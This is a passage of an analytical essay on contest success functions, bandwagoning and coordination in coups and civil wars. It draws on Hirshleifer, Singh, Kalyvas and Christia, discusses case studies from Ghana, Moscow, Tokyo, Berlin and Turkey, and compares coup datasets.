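Economists represent uncertain fights with a contest success function, which converts the forces on each side into a chance of winning. In a version that Gordon Tullock introduced to study competition for political favours, a side with forces *x* that faces forces *y* wins with probability

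*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, or how far superior force translates into success. Myerson uses *m* = 1.5. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning for two sizes of advantage.

| Decisiveness *m* | Advantage of 11 to 10 | Advantage of 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 55% |
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 3 | 57% | 77% |
| 10 | 72% | 98% |

As *m* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, however small its lead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that Lanchester's equations, a standard model of military combat, assume this. The coalition model does too.

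Decisiveness also affects whether followers should join the leading side. An officer who would lose three times as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one needs a 75% chance of success to join. The plotters can offer that chance with a lead of 3 to 2 if *m* is 3, but they need a lead of 3 to 1 if *m* is 1. An early success that starts a rush to join in one struggle can therefore leave everyone waiting in another where *m* is lower.

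Hirshleifer notes that *p* in the formula can stand for either a side's chance of winning everything or its share of the prize. Skaperdas (2006) observes that conflict researchers often fail to distinguish the two. With *m* = 1 and a lead of 3 to 2, the leading side has a 60% chance of total victory under the first interpretation and a lasting 60% share under the second. Here too, total victory requires the separate assumption that the sides cannot divide the prize. Both interpretations give one side almost everything only when *m* is very high.

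Chance is one reason for a low *m*. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas 2011) describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random factor. When luck dominates, *m* is close to zero and the fight resembles a lottery. When performance closely follows capacity, *m* is high. Hirshleifer describes a clean contest as one with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. He contrasts this with fights in which the losers have refuges, information is poor, and the victors grow tired or distracted. He uses the contrast to choose between two formulas, but these obstacles would plausibly also make a given advantage less decisive.

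Jia and Skaperdas represent a defender's advantage with a constant that multiplies the defender's whole term in the formula, *y*^*m*. To cancel a lead of 3 to 2, this constant must be 1.5 if *m* is 1, about 3.4 if *m* is 3, and about 58 if *m* is 10. A constant of a given size therefore preserves a division of power much more easily when fights are not very decisive. If a strong position instead made each defending soldier count as 1.5 soldiers, it would cancel the same lead for any *m*.

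Some versions also allow for stalemate. In one that Jia and Skaperdas discuss, a side wins only if it outperforms its opponent by a sufficient margin. The formula represents this by giving the opponent's forces extra weight. If that weight is double, one side leads 3 to 2 and *m* is 1, the stronger side wins 43% of the time, the weaker side wins 25% and neither wins in the remaining 32%. If *m* is 10, stalemates fall to about 2%.

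Researchers have made few attempts to estimate these functions from real wars. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the main data on individual battles cover fights between 1600 and 1989 that usually lasted no more than a day. Researchers can learn little from such data about a whole civil war, in which the loser of one battle can retreat and recruit, or about a coup in which few people fire a shot.

### When divided power lasts

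A modest advantage can become overwhelming if the winner of one round enters the next with more resources. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argues that because "success feeds on success", one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that *p* is each side's share of the available resources, and that each side puts its whole share into the next round. The ratio between the two shares is then raised to the power *m* every round. A ratio of 3 to 2, or 1.5 to 1, stays the same if *m* is 1, shrinks towards equality if *m* is 0.5, and reaches 38 to 1 after two rounds if *m* is 3. If *m* is 1.1, the ratio also grows without limit, but takes 20 rounds to reach 15 to 1. One side eventually gets nearly everything in both of the last two cases, but it would look like a sudden takeover only when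 *m* is 3.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, considers rivals who divide their effort between producing things and fighting over resources, with no authority above them. This arrangement lasts only if fighting is indecisive enough that extra effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if every rival's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Divided power can so break down even when fights are indecisive, if one rival becomes too poor to survive.

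Low decisiveness may still not be enough to keep power divided when there are many rivals. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models families that accumulate power across generations. Close rivals push one another to keep investing, so none can pull away. A family far ahead or far behind has less reason to invest, so a large gap can persist. Competition between close rivals can sustain equality in small societies, but past some population size equality always becomes unstable, and only dictatorships and narrow oligarchies last. The result concerns slow accumulation with no outside intervention, so it gives reason to doubt that divided power lasts by itself in a large society, but not to expect a sudden collapse.

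The losing side may also give up without losing everything. In the formula with *m*, a side that commits no forces gets nothing, so surrender never makes sense. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper proposes an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*y* − *x*))),

where *k* measures how much each unit of difference matters. A side that doesn't fight now keeps some chance or share, because a victor finds it costly to locate and seize everything. In one of his examples *k* is 0.04, and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none. The second still keeps 6.7% of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither fights, and they divide it equally. A later analysis of this model, *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer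 Contest*, finds four possible kinds of equilibrium: peace, submission, insurgency and war.

Submission in this model differs from bandwagoning because the weaker side does not lend its forces to the winner and keeps something it might use to resist later. The two can look alike from outside, since the weaker side stops resisting as soon as the stronger one mobilises.

### Hedging, neutrality and free-riding

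Followers can also delay a choice or commit only partly. Dragu and Polborn (2021) study officials whose ruler asks them to carry out illegal policies. Officials who may face punishment after the ruler falls put in less effort, so the ruler may prefer a legal policy that they will carry out properly.

Suppose an official chooses how much effort to put into supporting the ruler, from 0 to 1. If the ruler survives, the reward equals that effort. If the ruler falls, the punishment equals the square of the effort, because the new government overlooks small services but not large ones. The official's best effort is one-third if the ruler has a 40% chance of surviving, one-half at 50%, and three-quarters at 60%. Support rises steadily as the ruler's prospects improve, rather than jumping from nobody to everybody as it does in the basic coordination game.

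However, hedging does not always prevent a jump. Dragu and Polborn find that the officials also face a coordination problem, with more than one equilibrium. Officials who expect their colleagues to stall may do the same, so compliance with the ruler's orders could fall quite suddenly.

Neutral people can let power change hands quickly without joining the winner. In the usual contest models, Jia and Skaperdas explain, the outcome of a battle between two parties depends only on their own forces. If 75 rebels fight 50 loyalists while the other 875 soldiers stay in barracks, the rebels have the same 3 to 2 lead as they would in an army of 125. Afterwards, the winners still have to deal with 875 armed people who have no obligation to them. Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that standing aside can be the normal response when many parties compete. When the odds depend on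 the differences between the parties' forces, at most one party fights unless luck plays only a small part.

Free-riding mainly weakens resistance to the strongest side. Suppose that players in the coalition example suffer losses when they fight, and that the newcomer has power 8. Players 4 and 5 can defeat it with their combined 9, so player 3 can stay out and still benefit. Against a newcomer with power 10, the other two need player 3's help, so player 3 is no longer tempted to stay out. Help is easiest to obtain when the threat is greatest, but by then the coalition has little time left. If the newcomer grows from 10 to 13 before they act, all three together can no longer defeat it, because their combined power is only 12.

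### Conditions for a rush to the winner

Four conditions largely determine whether followers rush to join the leading side, as in the models of tipping and global games, or combine against it.

1. **Credible rewards.** Followers must believe that the winner will pay them. In the global game with equal stakes, officers who give a promised reward only an even chance of arriving can bring down regimes with strengths up to one-third, instead of one-half.
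2. **Punishment of the late.** The winner must treat early supporters better than people who waited. A purge that spares early supporters encourages people to join, but players in the coalition model gain nothing by being early, because a stronger partner will remove them anyway.
3. **Visibility of who is winning.** Followers converge on the same side most easily when its lead is common knowledge. If they distrust the leader, the same information tells them whom to combine against.
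4. **Continuing need for followers.** A winner who will still need soldiers, officials or tax collectors has a reason to keep promises to them.

The fourth condition makes it easier to recruit followers but harder to achieve a total victory. Followers whom the winner still needs can withdraw their work, so they keep some power and may be able to reverse the outcome. Rulers try to limit this power, but doing so has drawbacks. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes dictators who hire political loyalists for positions that require competence.

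A leader who never needs anyone can ignore all four conditions. A leader who needs followers only until victory has the greatest incentive to deceive them, and followers who understand that they won't be needed afterward should refuse to help. If they wrongly expect to remain useful, they may join as readily as they would join a leader who will keep needing them, and discover their mistake only when refusing no longer has any effect.

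## The record of coups: case studies and counts

Models can show how a rush to the winner might spread through an army, but testing whether officers behave that way requires evidence from real coups. That evidence is hard to find because there is rarely a written record of what officers expected their colleagues to do. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. The interviews cover ten attempts in Ghana, according to a passage by Singh quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). The book examines seven Ghanaian cases closely and adds the failed Soviet coup of August 1991.

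### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh's theory competes with two older ones. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* treats a coup much like a battle, which the side with better secrecy, speed and tactics should win. Other writers treat a coup as a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recalls a historian describing the July 1944 plot against Hitler as Nazi Germany's last ballot, in which only the generals could vote and almost all chose Hitler.

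Singh disputes the battle theory by arguing that both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it in a civil war. They use little force, and they usually surrender or flee when they start to lose. He disputes the election theory with his interviews, in which most of the officers said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers made them choose the side more likely to win. The Strategy Bridge adds that officers in Singh's interviews were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, which helps explain why coups kill so few people.

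The theories make different predictions when force, popularity and expectations favour different sides. If a coup is a battle, the stronger side should win even if everybody expects it to lose. If it is a coordination game, a weak and unpopular faction can win if officers believe their colleagues are about to join it.

The interviews are the most direct evidence of bandwagoning in coups, but officers gave them years later. Someone who helped a government that later fell has good reason to say that resistance was hopeless and that he was thinking of his men. An officer who acted from conviction, or for a promised promotion, might tell the same story. This would matter less if officers on losing sides described their choices the same way, and Singh did interview people from both sides of failed and successful coups.

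### Making a fact

Singh calls the central task of a coup "making a fact", which means convincing others that the coup has already succeeded so that they help it succeed. He explained how plotters do this in an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, recorded after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016. They seize the main television and radio stations, shut down the ones they don't need, and announce that they have already won. Orbach's summary of the book adds that they should not spend airtime arguing that their cause is just, because listeners need to hear that most of the important people have already pledged their support.

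The statement is more believable when a general reads it in person. He risks his life by showing his face, so viewers infer that he expects to win. The Turkish plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. Plotters also occupy places of little tactical value, such as the parliament building, to show that they are in control, as a conquering army does when it changes the flag. They speak of "the military" as if it were united, although a coup is usually a fight between factions within it.

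Violence can undermine bandwagoning. According to Singh, strong plotters carry out quick and almost silent coups, while weak ones must use force to make up for their weakness. Officers who hear shelling in the capital can therefore infer that somebody is still resisting.

The method depends on the plotters' rank. Senior generals can spread the belief that a coup is over through their connections and influence over other commanders. Middle-ranking and junior officers lack that reach, and Singh finds that their coups succeed less often and are more likely to end in bloodshed or civil war.

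### Accra, February 1966

The plotters who overthrew Ghana's government in 1966 announced its fall before they had defeated its guards. Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events* presents the account of the deposed president, Kwame Nkrumah, who was abroad at the time. By 6 a.m. on 24 February, the Accra police had rounded up most of the ministers. About thirty soldiers of the presidential guard were at Flagstaff House, the seat of the presidency, when the alarm was raised, and others slipped in through a back entrance to join them. The guards held up a rebel detachment of 124 men heading for the nearby radio station, and only eight got through.

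Eight men were enough to take the station, apparently because nobody there resisted. Colonel Kotoka arrived at 6 a.m. and announced that the army and police had taken over the government. An hour later, resistance was still increasing.

People elsewhere therefore heard that the coup had succeeded before it actually had. By the time the judges and the chief of defence staff declared their support, the plotters had already won. The soldiers who mattered were those who heard Kotoka at dawn and stayed in barracks, and they left much less of a record.

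Nkrumah had reason to exaggerate how close his guard came to saving him. Even if his details are right, they don't show how much the broadcast itself mattered, because the police had already arrested most of the cabinet. A provincial commander who wanted orders to resist might have found no minister free to give them.

Expectations are even harder to separate from sympathy in Ghana's next successful coup. The BBC's *1972* reported that Lieutenant Colonel Ignatius Acheampong, commander of the army's first brigade, took power in January 1972 while Prime Minister Kofi Busia was in London for medical treatment. The country's main airport closed to incoming flights, and its telephone links abroad stopped working. Acheampong declared on the radio that Busia was no longer in power and the army had taken over. He also gave reasons for the takeover, as he reminded journalists in a statement filmed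 for Reuters' *Ghana* (1972), so a successful broadcast can include a justification for the coup.

Many officers already had reasons to welcome the coup. EAUMF's *Lt. Col. Ignatius Kutu Acheampong overthrows Prof. Kofi Busia's government* describes Ewe officers who hoped to regain their influence and an army that resented orders to fight smuggling and cholera. After the coup, Acheampong brought the commanders of the navy, air force and police into his ruling council and dropped two lower-ranking army officers. Whatever his reasons, this reshuffle fits the commitment problem in Myerson's model, because people who could still cause trouble gained seats and junior officers had no way to hold him to any promise.

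### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, though its plotters had the force to win a battle against their opponents. The defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB belonged to the committee that declared a state of emergency on 19 August, while President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea. According to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported the coup. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed it from the parliament building in Moscow with far less force behind him.

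In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side won the struggle over expectations by spreading the message that the committee consisted of decrepit generals without a following and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but it reached the plotters as well as the public. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

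In this case, the plotters themselves wavered. They gave up because of what they expected their own soldiers to do, but they never gave the order that would have tested that expectation, so it is hard to tell whether they fell for a bluff or judged their soldiers correctly. If commanders had already decided not to fire on the crowd outside the parliament, that decision may explain the result better than Yeltsin's propaganda does.

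*Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, treats civilians as central to defeating coups. It argues that people resisting a coup should defend society rather than a particular building, through mass mobilisation, alliances and nonviolent discipline. Singh gives civilians a smaller role, arguing that they matter only if they can strongly influence officers. The two accounts are compatible if crowds help defeat coups by changing what officers expect other officers to do. A commander who doubts that his soldiers will shoot civilians has reason to think that other commanders doubt the same of theirs.

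### Tokyo, Berlin, Madrid and Ankara

Orbach's main objection to Singh is that ideology and civilian authority can decide a coup. His best evidence is from Tokyo, where on 26 February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers who assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. On the first day the army's leadership was divided, and the rebels' sympathisers held the stronger positions. Some undecided officers had begun to expect the rebels to win and were thinking of joining them.

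Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals did not act. The rebels regarded his authority as divine and had claimed only to be removing his treacherous advisers. Their senior allies withdrew their support. On the third and fourth days, the army as a whole turned against them and their soldiers deserted. The rebels did not fight to the end, even though they would probably face a firing squad.

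Events in Berlin on 20 July 1944 moved faster. In the early afternoon, when nobody could be sure whether Hitler had survived a bomb, the plotters influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army supported the coup. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations. Late in the afternoon Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the air that Hitler was alive, and even people who had supported the coup began to desert it. According to Orbach, the plotters and their enemies had both assumed that ordinary soldiers would never follow a coup while Hitler lived. After the announcement, further claims of universal support did not sound credible.

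In both cities, officers moved towards the side they expected to win, as Singh's coordination game predicts. But Orbach's cases undermine Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, because ideology affected those expectations. A Japanese officer who cared nothing for the emperor still had to consider how colleagues and soldiers who did care would act. Shared beliefs determine which announcements people will believe and whose orders they expect others to follow.

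Broadcasts can also start a rush back to the government. Singh's example is Spain in February 1981, when King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform, with all his medals, to oppose a coup. The broadcast made the king's opposition common knowledge among Spanish officers, and Singh credits it with defeating the coup.

The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a harder case for Singh. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced they were in control, but they failed to capture President Erdoğan. He addressed the nation through an aide's phone on CNN Türk, which the plotters had not yet shut down. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer make their victory look certain by seizing one television station, and that Singh should reconsider his dismissal of street protests.

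Erdoğan's message also went out on television, which fits Singh's view that social media may be a poor substitute for television because people receive its messages privately. But the Turkish case counts against his claim, which Marginal Revolution quotes, that there is no evidence that popular opinion affects coups. Erdoğan's appearance, the crowds and the plotters' clumsy announcement came within hours of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the coup's failure.

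It is also unclear how far these cases generalise. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his dataset begins in 1950, which, as Orbach points out, leaves out the interwar coups of Europe, China and Japan. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, suggests that countries used to bloodless coups need a different analysis from those where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy, such as Chile in 1973. Officers who have lived through several coups know roughly what happens to people who give in, while officers without that experience may fear the winning side too much to join it.

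### Counting coups

Researchers disagree about which events to count. Singh's definition, as Anderson quotes it, requires an explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces, intended to overthrow the government. It excludes conspiracies. An attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose dataset is a standard resource, count attempts by any elite within the state apparatus, including civilians.

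The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers more kinds of event, including plots that never went ahead. Its February 2026 version lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. The table compares these figures with a 2024 copy of Powell and Thyne's data and with Baker and colleagues' sample. That sample counts years in which a country had at least one coup event, rather than individual events.

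| Data | Events or coup-years | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Cline Center, conspiracies excluded | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, conspiracies included | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Baker and colleagues, conspiracies excluded | 641 | 376 | 59% |
| Baker and colleagues, conspiracies included | 839 | 376 | 45% |

About half of the coup attempts that plotters launch succeed, but the exact rate depends on the definitions. The Cline Center's list has grown by 180 events since 2023. Powell and Thyne had examined and discarded 66 of these, according to the center's version history.

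Datasets can code the same events differently even when the sequence is clear. In April 2002 Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, and loyal troops restored him within two days. The Cline Center records two successful coups, one on 12 April and another the next day. Under Singh's one-week rule, the first would count as a failure. Powell and Thyne's data list 13 coup attempts in Venezuela, none of them successful.

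Coup attempts have become much rarer. Powell and Thyne's figures, as On the Media reported them in 2016, show about twelve a year in the 1960s and three or fewer by the mid-2010s. On the Media also reported that recent plotters succeed more often than earlier ones, but Baker and colleagues describe the success rate as fairly stable.

### A global game estimated from coups

Baker and colleagues try to estimate the quantities in a global game from historical data. Their data cover 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021, including 463 with failed coups and 376 with successful ones. In their model, a coup attempt occurs whenever the average benefit of overthrowing the government is positive, and potential participants then play the global game. The benefit determines how often coups are attempted, and benefit and strength together determine how many succeed.

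The estimates for attempts are fairly precise. Coups are less common in countries that are richer, faster-growing, more democratic or under longer-lasting regimes. In the model, the average chance of a coup is 8% per country-year. The income coefficient implies that doubling a country's income per head, with everything else the same, would lower that chance to a little over 6%. These are associations, and Baker and colleagues don't present them as causal effects.

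The estimates for regime strength are less certain because only country-years with a coup provide evidence about it. In these data, coup-proofing measures, such as dividing the security forces, are associated with weaker regimes. The paper suggests that governments adopt these measures because they are vulnerable. In its simulation, more coup-proofing produces about 15% more successful coups. If the paper's explanation is right, this result reflects which regimes adopt the measures and does not show that the measures backfire.

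Estimating how noisy officers' information is requires data on how many people joined each coup. No dataset records that, so Baker and colleagues use labels in the Cline data instead. They treat conspiracies as weak attacks, with less than 10% participation, and popular revolts as strong ones, with more than 90%. All 198 weak attacks failed, and 71 of the 82 strong ones succeeded. They interpret this as a strong association between participation and success.

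Much of that association follows from the definitions. The Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) defines conspiracies as coups that never move beyond the planning stages. Baker and colleagues cite the 2023 version of the *Cline Center Coup d’État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues), and its documentation describes conspiracies as plots that the authorities thwarted before the plotters could carry them out. A conspiracy therefore cannot succeed. Officers never had the chance to decide whether to join, so these 198 cases provide no evidence about how participation affects the outcome.

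The label for strong attacks has a milder version of the same problem. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv, quotes an earlier edition of the codebook, which defines a popular revolt as an irregular change of regime driven by widespread discontent. In all of the definition's examples, a leader falls or resigns, or elites force a change of leadership. Coders have evidently applied the definition loosely, because 11 of the 82 strong attacks failed, but a mass uprising is still more likely to receive the label if it succeeds.

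The remaining 559 coups, two-thirds of the total, count as having between 10% and 90% participation only because they have neither label. In Thailand's 2014 coup, for example, the army overthrew the government under its own commander, and the coup has only the label "military" in the Cline data. A coup in which the army follows its commander without dissent would therefore count as having partial participation.

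This coding affects the main estimate. Without other explanatory variables, the estimated noise in people's information has a standard deviation of about 1.02, roughly as large as the variation in regime strength. With that much noise, participation differs by at most 38 percentage points between a regime so weak that it would fall by itself and one that nothing could overthrow. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.05, participation falls from practically everybody to practically nobody over the same range. The high estimate probably reflects the large middle category rather than a lack of sharp tipping in real coups, because the model can explain so many cases of apparent partial participation only by assuming that people are poorly informed.

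A simpler version of the model doesn't use the labels and assumes that information is almost perfect. It also assumes, without evidence from the data, that everybody joins a successful coup and nobody joins a failed one. Neither version can show whether officers rush to join the winner. The paper's findings about where coups happen depend much less on the labels and changed little in altered versions of the model.

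### Rank, force and the choice of moment

Sutton (2016) points out in a review of *Seizing Power* that Singh's statistical case for the coordination theory relies mainly on two patterns. Coups by senior officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. Separate data also show that coups from the top of the hierarchy succeed much more often than those from the lower and middle ranks.

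Both patterns have other explanations. Generals can influence expectations, but they also command more soldiers. Past successful coups may make officers expect the next one to succeed, or they may have succeeded because the state was weak and still is. According to The Strategy Bridge, officers probably would not hold earlier failures against a new and respected leader, since they could easily blame those failures on incompetence.

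Cases in which force and expectations favour different sides provide a better test. In Moscow, the side with more force lost. The 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, against the council that had replaced Nkrumah, is more ambiguous. The plotters controlled the messages officers received and created enough confusion to keep senior commanders from opposing them. Then loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. Singh counts the near-success as support for his theory, while The Strategy Bridge treats the outcome as a victory of loyalty over messaging.

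Both readings could be right about different people. Confusion stopped those who had to guess from a distance what was happening, but a few officers were close enough to act against the plotters directly, and did. This kind of bluff may therefore fail once somebody tests it.

Plotters also choose when to strike. Capozza argues that the success rate therefore reflects how much risk they accept. Plots with poor prospects may never appear in the datasets. Orbach describes the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of middle-ranking Japanese officers that planned to massacre the country's political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas. The group twice abandoned its plans when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist.

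Baker and colleagues instead assume in their model that a regime's strength has no effect on whether anyone tries to overthrow it. If plotters do wait for moments of weakness, some of what the paper attributes to a coup's benefits may be due to its chance of success.

Capozza's argument explains the average success rate better than the differences between countries and ranks. In Powell and Thyne's data, nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. If every Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance, the chance of all 13 failing would have been about 1 in 8,000. Some plotters must therefore accept much worse odds than others or badly misjudge their odds. The gap between ranks suggests the same, since junior officers who waited for odds as good as a general's should succeed about as often. Junior officers may have less to lose, or they may act because they expect to be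 arrested anyway.

This selection limits what we can learn from the record about bandwagoning in general. Most attempts in the data come from people who thought enough of their colleagues might follow them. Armies where nobody would follow a plotter produce few attempts, so they rarely appear in the data.

### How long coups last and when they escalate

The coup attempts described here were short. The Berlin plot collapsed within a day, the Turkish coup overnight, the Soviet one in three days and the Tokyo rebellion in four. But historians and political scientists didn't choose these cases for their length, and the main datasets can't show whether such short attempts are typical. The version of the Cline data that Baker and colleagues cite records the date of each event and the fate of the leader, but its documentation lists no field for how long the attempt lasted or whether fighting continued.

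The datasets also code each attempt as either a success or a failure. The Cline data list an event in Libya on 18 May 2014 as a failed coup attempt, and SamuelRiv's draft links that event to the country's second civil war. A count of successes and failures would show only that the government survived a challenge. Because the coding allows no other result, the fact that every recorded coup succeeds or fails is not evidence that coups produce all-or-nothing outcomes.

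Many rulers maintain presidential guards, militias or militarised police to offset the regular army, which makes long fights more likely. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and finds that coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed. But resentment of the rival forces can provoke new attempts, and their presence can turn a coup into a civil war.

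The coordination game suggests why. Officers of one army share commanders and can expect to keep their careers under a new government. A presidential guard has its own chain of command, and a victorious army may disband it, so its members gain less by changing sides. They resemble the hostile brigades in the altered two-officer game, for whom fighting was better than submitting. Nkrumah's guard fought on after most of Ghana's security forces had accepted the coup, but it was too small to hold out past the second day.

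De Bruin's finding about success appears to conflict with the estimate by Baker and colleagues, in which coup-proofing is associated with weaker regimes. But the two studies use different measures, and coup-proofing includes more than rival forces. De Bruin's result is better evidence of what rival forces do during a coup, because Baker and colleagues suspect that their estimate reflects which governments adopt coup-proofing.

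### After a failed coup

When a coup fails, the surviving government may become much more powerful. *The Rush to Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, 2023) found that dictators who survive a failed coup tend to concentrate power in their own hands soon afterwards. A failed attempt reveals who was disloyal and gives the ruler a pretext to remove them and others who might organise the next one. In Myerson's terms, the ruler loses the court that could have enforced past promises.

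A failed coup can therefore leave the ruler with more complete control than before. The ruler can take months or years to remove rivals and replace them with dependents. A dataset that records only that the coup failed would not show this change.

A leader who survives a coup attempt does not always come out stronger. Gorbachev returned to Moscow after the Soviet coup collapsed, but the officers and officials who abandoned the plotters did not rally to him. Yeltsin had led the resistance and gained most from its success. By the end of December 1991, the Soviet Union had dissolved and Gorbachev was out of office.

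## Civil wars, alliances and conquest

Coups usually take place among officers who share a capital, a payroll and a chain of command. In a civil war, each side has its own territory, money and army, so people who each join the likely winner can end up on different sides.

Suppose a hundred officers will each join a plot only if at least 60% of their colleagues do. Half of them serve in the capital and half in a distant province. So far, 40 officers in the capital have joined and 15 in the province. If everyone looks at the army as a whole, 55% is too few and the plot collapses. If they look only at the officers around them, they see 80% support in the capital and 30% in the province. The capital goes over to the plotters while the province stays loyal, leaving the country with two governments.

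### Civilians and the side that controls their village

In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes what civilians want from what they do. A rice farmer in the South Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The communist Vietcong guerrillas could claim the support of 90% of the villagers, while the government's village chief reported a turnout above 95%, with almost every vote going to anti-communists.

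In the next chapter, *A Theory of Irregular War II*, Kalyvas argues that civilians mostly collaborate with whichever side controls their area. Collaborators also help an army gain control, but as a war goes on, control increasingly outweighs people's earlier politics in determining which side they help.

A veteran of the American Revolution recalled that after the British won at Camden in August 1780, all but eight men in his North Carolina militia company joined the loyalists. British reports from southern Greece in 1947 describe a largely anti-communist population giving in to communist guerrillas because the government could not protect it. When government troops occupied guerrilla areas in early 1949, people were surly and suspicious for a few days, but began to cooperate once they realised that the troops meant to stay.

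Expecting one side to win the war is only one of the reasons Kalyvas gives for this behaviour. An army in control can also punish opponents, shield its helpers from the other side's revenge, and recruit young men whose families then support it. People could collaborate for these reasons even with an army that everybody expected to lose eventually. Bandwagoning in the strict sense is easier to recognise when people change sides as the outcome becomes clearer. Between 10% and 20% of the Soviet partisans in 1944 had collaborated with the Germans. A Taliban fighter who defected in 2001, after the United States had backed the rival Northern Alliance, said, "I am joining the Northern Alliance because they are stronger now."

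Collaboration can speed up victory, because each captured district supplies recruits and informers who help the army take the next one. But the army has to stay in a district to benefit, and full control of a country takes far more troops than most armies in a civil war have. Near the front in the Spanish Civil War, the village of Valdemora sent food to soldiers of both sides. If each army firmly holds a large area, civilians who side with their local rulers help keep the country divided. In *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (2025), Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa argue that armed groups attack their rivals to avoid such partial control when battle offers better prospects than violence against civilians.

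Kalyvas's examples come from dozens of wars, but he chose them to illustrate the argument, so they cannot show how often civilians behave this way. In some cases, people may also have welcomed an army they had secretly preferred. That explanation does not fit the refugee camps of the Vietnam War. When the authorities forced peasants to move into government-controlled areas, many became more sympathetic to the Vietcong. Most still cooperated with the government, and the camps never became a serious security problem.

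### Armed groups that keep changing partners

Commanders with their own soldiers have more choice than villagers. Fotini Christia, in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), argues that armed groups try to side with the winner as long as they have a credible guarantee that it will not strip them of power afterwards. Usually nobody can give that guarantee, so groups prefer a coalition just large enough to win, in which they get a bigger share of power and have less to fear from their partners.

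Suppose three groups have 40%, 35% and 25% of the military power, and allies divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. The weakest group would get 38% of the spoils by winning with the strongest and 42% by winning with the middle one. If the strongest group then wins some battles, their shares of power might become 48%, 30% and 22%. The weakest group would now get 31% of the spoils with the strongest but still 42% with the middle one. The strongest group's success drives the weakest away, which is the opposite of bandwagoning. But if the strongest group reaches 55% of the power, the other two cannot defeat it even together, and each does best to seek terms. The coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues has a similar threshold at one half, but its winner offers no terms.

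Christia counted alliance changes in 53 civil wars with more than two sides. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of them and at least three times in 27. In the average war, 46% of the original groups split internally. Ethnic and religious identities change too slowly to explain so many switches, but the counts alone do not show that fear of a strong ally caused them.

After Afghanistan's Soviet-backed government fell in 1992, the Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum first allied with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and then turned against him. The Hazara leader Abdul Ali Mazari fought against the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and later beside him. According to Christia, this constant switching kept any group from gaining the upper hand, until the Taliban persuaded many factions to stop balancing and join them as the winning side. By autumn 1998 the Taliban held almost 90% of the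 country.

In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2*, McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues (2013) review Christia's book and raise several objections. Costantino Pischedda points out that a bare majority takes longer to win and can lose its lead if one foreign backer withdraws, so a cautious group might prefer a larger coalition. Fear of the strongest side also does not always unite the others. Pischedda lists weak rebels who fought one another while facing a much stronger government, as the Tamil Tigers and their rivals did in Sri Lanka in 1986. In Bosnia, Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 although the Serbs were the strongest side, and they reunited only under intense American pressure.

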